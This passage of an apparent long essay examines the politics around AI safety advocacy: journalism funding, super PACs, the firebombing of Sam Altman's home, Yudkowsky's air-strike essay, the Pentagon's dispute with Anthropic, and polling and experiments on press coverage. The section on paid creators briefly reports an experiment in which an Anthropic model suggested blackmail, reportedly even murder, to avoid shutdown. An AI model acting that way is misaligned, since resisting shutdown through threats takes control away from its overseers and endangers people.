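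Tarbell discloses its involvement. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* begins by quoting the line that appears under articles the center has supported. The line names Tarbell but not Moskovitz, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn of his connection.

OpenAI complained to NBC about an October 2025 article, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Tarbell told Semafor that it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. The Dossier replies that a funder doesn't need to edit anyone's work if it chooses which reporters to pay. This is a good answer, since an editor who could only commission articles would still have a great deal of power over a newspaper. A panel of judges scores the applications for Tarbell's article grants, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree.

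It is harder to say how Tarbell has used this power. Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* lists six subjects for the 2026 round of grants, worth $1,000 to $20,000 each. They include employment, the military, China and the leading AI companies, but not extinction. Many of the resulting articles will be critical of the industry, as business reporting often is. To find out whether Tarbell tilts the coverage, someone would have to compare its fellows' articles with those of other reporters at the same newspapers.

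The sums are growing. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported Tarbell's new plans and described it as close to the AI safety movement. The money can pay for whole reporting teams and media ventures, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). The first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR will get a separate $250,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A newspaper can turn down money for one article more easily than a producer can lose the grant that pays for a show, so the firewall will matter more.

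### Leading the Future and the opposing money

In late 2023 Politico quoted a complaint that the money for AI policy staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in EA's favour, according to a repost of its article *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. By 2024 this had changed, and IBM and Meta were leading a campaign against strict rules, with help from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, according to a Politico article quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

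The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main donors were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has since backed out of a second gift.

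Leading the Future's chief target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. The newsletter *The Influence Machine* found in election filings that an affiliate of the group had spent more than $4.4 million against him. The advertisements attacked his past work at Palantir, which they linked to deportations, although one of the donors had co-founded the company. None of the advertisements disclosed that the people paying for them were worried about AI regulation.

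The safety side raises political money too. Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who want AI rules, had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). American law does not require non-profits of its type to name their donors, so the complaint about hidden money applies to it more than it did to Horizon.

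Anyone who rejects the warnings because Moskovitz paid for some of them should also reject the reassurances that Andreessen paid for. People could instead judge both by their arguments and evidence.

### Paid creators

Both sides also pay people who make videos. The Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a programme for online creators and plans to spend $100,000 a month on it. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single video it paid someone else to make. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports creators for eight weeks and requires 60 per cent of what they publish in that time to be about AI's effects on society.

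On the other side, *Wired* reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, was paying influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's.

These payments don't always buy agreement. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Chasing views may distort the message more than sponsorship does. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models suggested it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views.

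### Bigger totals, and money from Anthropic

The totals being cited keep growing. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's agenda, counted $5.9 billion over six years, almost six times Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1 billion. The Washington Examiner presented this as money for shaping the debate about AI, but by its own description the total includes money for left-of-centre political causes and non-profit grants in general.

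In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, the conservative data analyst DataRepublican announced a map of the whole EA network, which she called her biggest project yet. Her announcement essay is mostly about philosophy. She argues that people who multiply any chance of extinction by an enormous loss never need to show how the disaster would happen, only that its probability is above zero. This is a good objection only to people who rely on a tiny probability. She also suggests that effective altruists would be "just as scared" in a world without AI, but that is a guess about their psychology that no map of grants could confirm.

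The largest sum is still to come. Employees and founders of AI companies have pledged large parts of their shares to charity. Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to effective altruism, estimates in *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) that well over $100 billion could become available once the companies go public. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* credits AI investments with reviving a movement that many had written off after FTX.

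*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the movement's own forum, raises the concern that Anthropic's people will soon be paying for the organisations that are supposed to watch companies like Anthropic. Donors whose fortunes depend on an AI company have little reason to fund a panic that might close it, and more reason to prefer grantees who ask for moderate rules and leave the company in business. The article in The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company's safety practices. He sees a real risk that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

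## The charge that safety advocates are disloyal or dangerous

In 2026 critics began to describe the AI safety community as a danger to the public and to the United States, whereas most earlier critics had called it odd or self-interested. Some blamed its warnings for an attack on Sam Altman's home. Others said it was serving China's interests, and the Trump administration presented effective altruism as a creed opposed to American values. People can lose contracts, jobs or their freedom because of accusations like these, so the accusations need much better evidence than jokes about the community's group houses do.

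### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring no one. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) says he had tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a jug of kerosene. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors say he told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying the names and addresses of AI company executives. He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

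Officials think Moreno-Gama acted because he feared that AI would destroy humanity. World Journal's *奧特曼住宅縱火案同謀？*, which relays San Francisco Chronicle reporting, says that police found a manifesto encouraging others to follow his example. A neighbour told them he was obsessed with AI and had said at a barbecue that it could destroy the world. Investigators were also looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, to find out whether she had helped him.

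Some commentators called the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail an activist for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes him writing online, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

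Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But Liron Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI, said on his podcast that Moreno-Gama was a member "in the sense that they joined the Discord", and that he supported the group's mission. Shapira also recalled other users firmly telling Moreno-Gama that taking matters into his own hands was "not what we do", though he wasn't sure of Moreno-Gama's exact words. Anyone could join the server, so Moreno-Gama's connection to the organisation was slight, though his connection to the belief was more substantial if prosecutors are right about his motive.

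### Air strikes and incitement

Critics who blamed the community's rhetoric often pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on training very large AI models. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and should fear a shooting war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. As Shapira remembers it, Marc Andreessen treated the word "airstrikes" as proof that the people who fear AI had become a violent movement.

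After the attack, Shapira invited anyone who agreed with that reading to debate him, and Steven Balik, a short seller who writes about technology, accepted. Balik had called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" (an esoteric terrorist). Shapira asked whether this was inflammatory too, and Balik answered that a man who mentions air strikes deserves the name. But he also thought Yudkowsky was "full of hot air more than anything". Shapira argued in defence that a treaty needs enforcement, and that governments use force to uphold serious treaties if nothing else works.

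Shapira is right about what the passage means. Asking governments to use force is different from inviting private citizens to use it. The proposal is still alarming, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that kills millions of people, and governments would be taking that risk on the basis of a forecast. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's policy, but it doesn't make him an advocate of firebombing houses. American law treats speech as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and a three-year-old essay about treaties falls far short of that standard.

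Moral responsibility can extend beyond legal responsibility. Someone who believes that a few executives will soon kill everyone may decide that attacking them is self-defence. People who spread that belief can foresee that some listener will reason this way, so critics argue that they share the blame if one attacks.

This argument would apply to any warning about a great wrong. It would make campaigners who call abortion murder responsible for the shooting of doctors, and climate scientists responsible for an attack on an oil executive. Anyone who accepts it in one of these cases should accept it in all of them. People also have to be able to say that a danger is real when it is. It seems fairer to ask advocates to claim no more than they believe, to condemn violence plainly and to give frightened people something lawful to do. PauseAI does this last part rather well through its protests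 and lobbying. An essay that tells readers they are almost certainly doomed does it badly, because people who think nothing lawful can work have less reason to obey the law.

If Moreno-Gama's lawyer is right about his mental state, warnings about AI may have influenced his choice of target without making him violent, because delusions are often about whatever people are talking about at the time. eWeek reports that Altman, who posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler after the attack, accepted that fear of AI was justified.

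Prominent advocates condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Others gave practical reasons against violence, some of which the newsletter The AI Daily Brief collected. David Krueger, an AI researcher, said terrorism would discredit the movement and justify a crackdown on dissent. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, said killing for a cause makes any leader who later supports that cause look like a coward giving in to terrorists.

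An accelerationist account on X objected that such condemnations rest mainly on the consequences of violence, which seems to leave room for violence that works. The objection has some merit, because many people in the AI safety community do judge actions by their results, and the Zizians had already shown how badly odd reasoning about violence can end. But it doesn't apply to Aguirre, or to PauseAI, which said that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman". The practical argument against violence may also be the only one that can persuade someone who has already convinced himself that murder is justified.

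### The claim that slowing down serves China

Yáñez-Richards reports that Trump denounced what he called a conspiracy against data centres and said it helped only China. The claim about China deserves a serious answer, because if America stopped developing advanced AI and China didn't, China could take the lead in a technology with obvious military uses. People who fear AI should dislike that outcome too, since the dangerous AI would still be built, in another country.

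For this reason, most proposals for a slowdown, including Amodei's essay, depend on other countries joining in. The notes to one of Shapira's episodes mention the essay's caveat about China and its support for controls on chips, and link to a report that China rejected Amodei's call. The reported rejection counts against the view that a slowdown is a Chinese plan, though a government might refuse to slow down and still welcome a slowdown by its rival.

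Some critics also questioned safety advocates' loyalty. The author Robert Wright answered them in May 2026 in the essay "AI and the New McCarthyism", which Shapira's notes describe as being about "the pro-AI lobby smearing Sanders, Tegmark, and Krueger as China stooges". Senator Bernie Sanders has brought Chinese and American computer scientists together to warn about AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Wright's title refers to Joseph McCarthy, the senator who in the 1950s accused officials and others of serving communism, usually with very little evidence.

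The comparison is fair when a critic's only evidence is that someone wants a policy that China might also like. The American chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition against nuclear tests that thousands of scientists signed. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security demanded the names of people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused to give them. The Soviet Union did want a test ban, but by 1963 the American government wanted one too, and it signed one because the ban served both countries. A secret payment from Beijing or instructions from its officials would be real evidence of disloyalty, but a meeting with Chinese scientists is not, because anyone who wanted an international agreement would arrange one.

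### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

The administration's dispute with Anthropic began with a contract. In February 2026 the company refused to lift two restrictions on military use of its model Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on weapons that operate without human control. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, gave the company until a Friday to drop them or lose a $200 million contract and be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger security. The administration also threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over private industry. That Friday Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

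The Dossier took the government's side. It pointed out that Anthropic had just loosened its own safety policy because of competition and had accepted money from Qatar's state investment fund, so it seemed to stand on principle only when the American military was the customer. The charge of hypocrisy might be deserved, but it doesn't show whether the technology is reliable enough to fire weapons. The article's better argument is that the Pentagon wanted only lawful uses, so the company was trying to act as "an additional governance layer on top of the government itself".

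Anthropic's reason for the restriction on weapons was a technical limit of its product. An air force would not let the manufacturer of its engines choose its targets, but it would listen if the manufacturer said the engines fail in the cold. The restriction on surveillance is harder to judge. Anthropic said that no law governs how AI may be used for it. If so, a promise to use Claude lawfully excludes very little, and Congress should decide what to allow, since neither Amodei nor Hegseth was elected to write laws. Hegseth's threats are also hard to reconcile. One implies that Claude is too risky for the government's suppliers to use, and the other implies that the government must force Anthropic to provide it.

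### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Singer reports that he said researchers at the company believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. The warning reached the floor of Congress, and Shapira calls it "the Coxon moment". Wright told Shapira that OpenAI's hacking agents were mostly responsible for the change in mood. A few days after the resignation, Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and other industry leaders, now including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, broadly agreed.

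Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that on 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". By the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes posts like these as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The slogan appeared within days of Amodei's essay and seven months after the argument over the contract, and either may have prompted it, although The New Republic thought it had come "seemingly unprompted".

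That month Palantir's Shyam Sankar made an intellectual version of the charge, writing that the old communist vanguard claimed to know where history must go and that the new one claims to know humanity's probable future. Both, he argued, use a complicated theory to conclude that a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good (Yáñez-Richards gives the passage in Spanish). This is a reasonable warning about experts who trust their own models too much. But Lenin's party seized power and banned its opponents, whereas the people Sankar criticises mostly publish their reasoning and ask legislatures to pass laws. "For their own good" is also slightly inaccurate, because a rule can restrict some people to protect others, as a ban on dumping arsenic in a river restricts a factory to protect the people downstream.

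The next week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for Axios and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, so the usual name "White House memo" is a little misleading. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", as well as possible machine minds over Americans. Some effective altruists do worry about the suffering of farmed shrimp.

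The memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. It also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting Amodei to any of them. Daniela Amodei has said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology." But she is married to GiveWell's co-founder, and The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes her brother's personal and professional circle as entwined with the movement. The memo was right that the ties exist, but they are poor evidence of what Amodei wants for America.

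A senior official told Axios that months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". Some people outside Trump's circle were also hostile to the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told the same reporters that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, argued that AI doomerism was far from the movement's worst excess.

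Amodei's opponents sent a second document to the White House before he dined with Trump on 27 September. According to Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, nobody knew where it came from. It accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and called the contract dispute a "clear example of Dario showing he doesn't trust President Trump". It also imitated the president's style, answering one of Amodei's forecasts about jobs with "WRONG!" By this point the charge was disloyalty to Trump himself. Two days later Trump hosted the AI companies' leaders and was, in Shapira's phrase, "making nice with Dario", which suggests that he, at least, did not regard Amodei as an enemy of the country.

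### Who should set the limits

Apart from its slogans, the administration has an argument that does not depend on anyone being a traitor. It argues that AI may help determine which country is richest and best armed, so people whom voters can remove should make the major decisions about it. Effective altruists have unusual values and few hold elected office, yet they influence the country's limits on AI through companies, grants and advisers in Congress. People who weigh Americans equally with everyone else, including people not yet born, might accept sacrifices on America's behalf that most Americans would refuse.

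Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* makes the point about values more gently than the memo does. It says that your daughter's smile is dearer to you than a stranger's, and that our obligations, like our loves, belong to a particular place and body. Many philosophers agree that we owe more to the people close to us, and a government owes its own citizens more than a charity does. An effective altruist can accept all this and still give a tenth of her salary to people in Malawi, because the money is hers to spend as she chooses.

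The argument is strong against a private veto, and Anthropic's restrictions on Claude came close enough to one to make the complaint understandable. It is weaker against Coxon or PauseAI, who can only try to persuade people. A democracy lets citizens with unusual ethics petition the government, as Quakers did against slavery. Altman, Huang and Sankar weren't elected either. Officials can reply that voters elected Trump, who wants to build AI quickly. That is a good reply on policy, because an election gives a president the authority to decide how much risk the country should take. But an election result isn't evidence of how large the risk is, so it can't support the claim that the risk is a "hoax".

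Most of the unusual values are also irrelevant to the warning. A machine that killed everyone would kill American families too, so people don't need to care about distant strangers or future generations to want to prevent it. Those values matter more if the danger is very unlikely, because then preventing it becomes a priority only if you count a great many future lives.

### Singer's answer

Peter Singer, whom the memo called an intellectual forerunner of effective altruism, thought at first that the Pentagon's slogan was satire. In his column, he complained that the memo exaggerated his importance and brought up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without giving his reasons. He cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61 per cent would spend the movement's resources on people and animals suffering now and 35 per cent leaned towards long-term causes,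 which then included AI safety. The survey undercuts the line about hypothetical people, though he admitted that opinion in the movement has since moved towards AI.

Singer says he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. He now thinks controlling AI is no longer a long-term question, and he fears that making it a partisan issue will prevent the international cooperation it needs. He also cites a March poll in which 66 per cent of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. The poll is his best reply to the complaint about unelected people, since most voters seem to side with them on this question.

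Singer's second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), is angrier. He rejects "bad faith attacks" on people who have done more for the global poor than their attackers, and contrasts the movement's donations with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. The contrast is a fair answer to the charge that effective altruists are bad people. But a generous donor can be wrong about AI, and saving children from malaria gives nobody the right to decide what the Pentagon may do with software. Singer is more convincing when he says that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do as we wish, and that the hacking incidents of 2026 support their warning.

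### When the critic is a government

Governments are entitled to criticise, and a minister who thinks a campaign is mistaken should say so. The slogan on X broke no obvious rule. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may attack a group's views but may not use threats to make others punish the group for them.

A newspaper can damage a reputation, but a government can also cancel a contract or order an audit. Hegseth had already shown how much pressure a department can put on a company, and Curi and Caputo note that the hostility worried investors as Anthropic prepared to go public. Such pressure gives people a reason to play down their connections to effective altruism, and critics can then present that reticence as further evidence of a plot. The press also reports official hostility whether or not it is justified.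 Khaleej Times was still repeating the line about shrimp in November, alongside the *New York Post*'s "wacky cult" and the *Daily Caller*'s "AI Doomsday Cartel".

The word "Americanism" matters more because of a 2025 presidential directive. *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech*, by the free-speech group FIRE, explains that the directive lists "anti-Americanism" among the signs of the political violence it is supposed to combat. A task force at the tax agency has since opened at least four criminal investigations and referred tax-exempt groups for audit. FIRE doesn't report that any of these cases involves effective altruism or AI. But many organisations in the AI safety community are tax-exempt charities, and a man who shared their fears is awaiting trial for attempted murder, so an official who wanted a pretext to investigate them could easily find one.

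## How common hostile coverage is, and whether it changes minds

Many people in the AI safety community believe that most press coverage of them is hostile. They may be right, but the articles they remember are mostly the ones their friends complained about, and people rarely complain about fair articles. Testing the belief would require choosing a sample of articles without regard to tone and counting the hostile ones. Researchers have done something similar for news about AI, but their larger studies did not do it for news about the people who warn about AI.

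### What studies of AI news counted

News sites covered AI more often and with more worry after ChatGPT launched. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. They used software to label the kind of situation described in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. If a sentence reported that artists were warning against AI images, for example, the software labelled it as a warning and the artists as the speakers.

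After ChatGPT's release, the number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. The number of such articles therefore rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to 377, although their share grew fairly modestly. The warning label became up to three times as common. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase concerned particular abuses such as fraud, though vague references to danger roughly doubled too.

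According to Ryazanov and colleagues, most earlier studies had found that press coverage of AI was positive overall. The press therefore grew more alarmed about AI in the same months that the AI safety community became well known, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that journalists simply ridiculed the danger. But a respectful report of Geoffrey Hinton's warning and a column mocking it would both count as warnings in the study. The sample also excluded paywalled sites, including *The New York Times*, whose article on Slate Star Codex is probably the subject of the community's best-known grievance.

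Extinction is a fairly small part of the coverage of AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to find and sort the harms mentioned in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37.3 per cent mentioned social, economic or environmental harm and 31.1 per cent mentioned deliberate misuse. Only 20 per cent mentioned failures of AI systems themselves, a category that includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability.

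Within that category, left-wing American outlets tended to write about weaknesses such as guardrails that are easy to get around, while right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm or extinction. This is surprising given what a Republican administration said about doomers two years later. But Allaham and colleagues support the finding with examples rather than a count, and they could retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they identified.

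In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They identified three main debates, and the choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up was central to one of them. This finding doesn't show how often journalists treat one side as ridiculous.

Measuring how common hostile coverage is would be tedious but not difficult. A researcher could collect every article in a fixed set of outlets that mentions effective altruism, the rationalists or any of a list of well-known advocates. Readers with no stake in the dispute could then separate the ridicule from the criticism. They should do the same for articles about other groups, such as climate campaigners and cryptocurrency investors. Without that comparison, a high count might show only that magazine profiles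 tend to be unkind.

### The complaint that the press is too credulous

Some critics think reporters treat the people who warn about AI much too kindly. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that the press has presented extreme forecasts as news without paying enough attention to who funds the forecasters. Emily Bender complains that reporters defer to industry insiders over everyone else. Many reports fit these descriptions. Coverage that puts a researcher's 10 per cent chance of extinction in the headline without examining how he arrived at it is credulous, even if he turns out to be right.

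Some evidence supports Bender's complaint about who gets quoted. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of British and American coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the space. Women made up only 6 per cent of the experts, and reporters favoured people in industry over academics. But that study came out before ChatGPT, and industry experts in those years were at least as likely to be promising driverless cars as warning of catastrophe.

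The same review mentions another study, of 3,098 articles published over 11 years by four British and American outlets. A small group of journalists wrote a disproportionate share of them, and Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200, or about one in 15. A single reporter's opinion of a community can therefore affect much of what the public reads about it.

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026, shows that hostile treatment is far from universal. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asked people who fear extinction, people who expect wonders and the heads of leading AI companies what world his child would live in. The film let those who fear extinction explain themselves at length to an audience that had mostly never heard of them. Some reviewers found it a helpful introduction. Others repeated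 the complaint of credulity, saying Roher had been too easy on the executives and had taken both the pessimists and the optimists too much at their word.

Both complaints can be sincere and accurate. Suppose that in one month a newspaper prints ten reports that repeat a warning about extinction without questioning it, and one long profile that treats the people who give such warnings as cranks. A rationalist would remember the profile, especially if it was about friends, while Bender would remember the ten reports.

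People on opposite sides can also disagree about the same report. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students television news about a massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour, and each group expected it to turn neutral viewers against their side. This is a reason to distrust either group's complaints as a measure of bias, though it doesn't show that the truth lies halfway between them.

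### What the public thinks of effective altruism

Most Americans have no opinion of effective altruism because they have never heard of it. Before FTX collapsed, the survey in *How many people have heard of effective altruism* found that far fewer people claimed to know the term than "molecular gastronomy". Even those claims may be too high, since people will say they recognise almost any phrase made of familiar words. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* responded to a high YouGov figure by testing whether people understood the term. It estimated in October 2023 that about 3 per cent had really heard of effective altruism, or 1 per cent by a stricter standard. This was roughly the same as in May 2022, so a year of headlines about Sam Bankman-Fried had done little to make the movement better known.

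Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, ran the most detailed survey. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After reading people's explanations of effective altruism, the researchers put real awareness of it at 1 to 2 per cent or less.

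Among those who did know about effective altruism, 65 to 70 per cent were positive about it and 20 to 28 per cent were negative, depending on how strictly the researchers tested awareness. The previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*, had found 51 per cent positive and 38 per cent negative by the strict test. Few people pass that test (1 per cent of 5,600 is 56 people), and Elsey and Moss found no reliable change between the two surveys. They also showed a short description of the movement to people who hadn't heard of it, and 57 per cent responded positively, 36 per cent neutrally and 7 per cent negatively. The description mentioned cost-effective charities before AI, so these responses are weak evidence of how people would react to a newspaper profile.

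The collapse of FTX is probably the best available test of how bad publicity affected effective altruism, though the coverage reported a real crime rather than ridiculing the movement. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* compiled surveys from before and after the collapse. Among members of the general public who knew of effective altruism, about 99 per cent did not mention FTX, and attitudes stayed positive. Of 233 students who had come across the movement, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it was or where they had heard of it.

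In the 2025 survey, among people who passed the strict test, those who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism less favourably, at 4.4 on average, against 5.6 for those who had not. The scandal did not necessarily cause this gap, because people who follow financial news may differ from others in other ways. Some may also, as Elsey points out, have heard of effective altruism only because of FTX, so they had no earlier good opinion for the scandal to damage.

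Opinion of the movement fell more clearly among its own members. Their satisfaction dropped by half a point to one point out of ten, and more than 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Among 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43 per cent gave a lower score afterwards and 4 per cent gave a higher one. Members had read far more about the collapse than the public had, and many had reason to feel personally betrayed.

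All these surveys came before September 2026, when the White House memo and the Pentagon's slogan gave effective altruism more publicity than it had received in years. The major polls that autumn covered AI and the companies that make it, not the movement. The closest question was in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of those leaders had just warned the public about AI, but most people would have distrusted them anyway, so the result doesn't measure trust in Eliezer Yudkowsky or a PauseAI protester.

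### Experiments on insults and motives

Experiments can show whether an attack changes minds, and surveys can't, because in an experiment the researcher randomly chooses who sees the attack. The most useful experiments here come from other fields. Hoes and Gilardi's tested headlines about AI itself, not attacks on the people who warn about it.

Attacking a scientist's motives can make people doubt the scientist's claims. In 2018 Ralph Barnes and colleagues published two experiments in which 439 students and 199 other adults read scientific claims, each followed by some criticism. Saying that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered belief in the claim about as much as attacking the evidence for it or accusing the scientist of fraud. Insulting the scientist's education or calling his past work sloppy had little effect.

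This suggests that the charge of being bought does more harm than jokes about Harry Potter. Responding to that charge can be reasonable, since a warning is weaker evidence when it comes from someone who profits from warnings. But treating a financial interest as fraud goes too far. The experiments used isolated claims from scientists the readers knew nothing about, and nobody replied to the criticism. People who read about AI have usually heard from several sides already, so the effect on them may well be smaller.

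Jokes about odd people could still make readers less willing to act. In 2013 Nadia Bashir and colleagues gave Canadians an article urging them to live more sustainably. Readers were less willing to follow the advice when the article's author seemed to be a stereotypical environmentalist, who held rallies outside chemical laboratories, than when he raised money for local groups. If the same applies to AI safety, a profile full of polyamory and group houses might put readers off joining a campaign without changing how dangerous they think AI is. The study measured willingness to act, so it doesn't show whether readers also became less worried about the climate.

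The study closest in subject is an experiment on nanotechnology, which was also new and unfamiliar to most people. Ashley Anderson and colleagues showed a sample of Americans a neutral blog post followed by either polite or insulting comments. The insults pushed people with different existing feelings about nanotechnology further apart in their views of its risks. This suggests that calling people doomers or idiots might divide readers instead of winning them over, although the commenters in the experiment were insulting each other, not an expert who had issued a warning.

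Testing the word "doomer" directly would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show every participant the same warning, attribute it at random to "an AI researcher", "an AI pessimist" or "an AI doomer", and ask how likely the warning is to be true. Half of each group could also read a line about the speaker's funding, so that researchers could compare how much the label and the funding line each reduced belief in the warning.

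### Public concern, and what it can't show

Public worry about AI has persisted through years of ridicule. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent at the end of 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) cites a recent Pew survey in which the share was again 52 per cent, while only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Because answers depend heavily on wording, Roser compared five surveys, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

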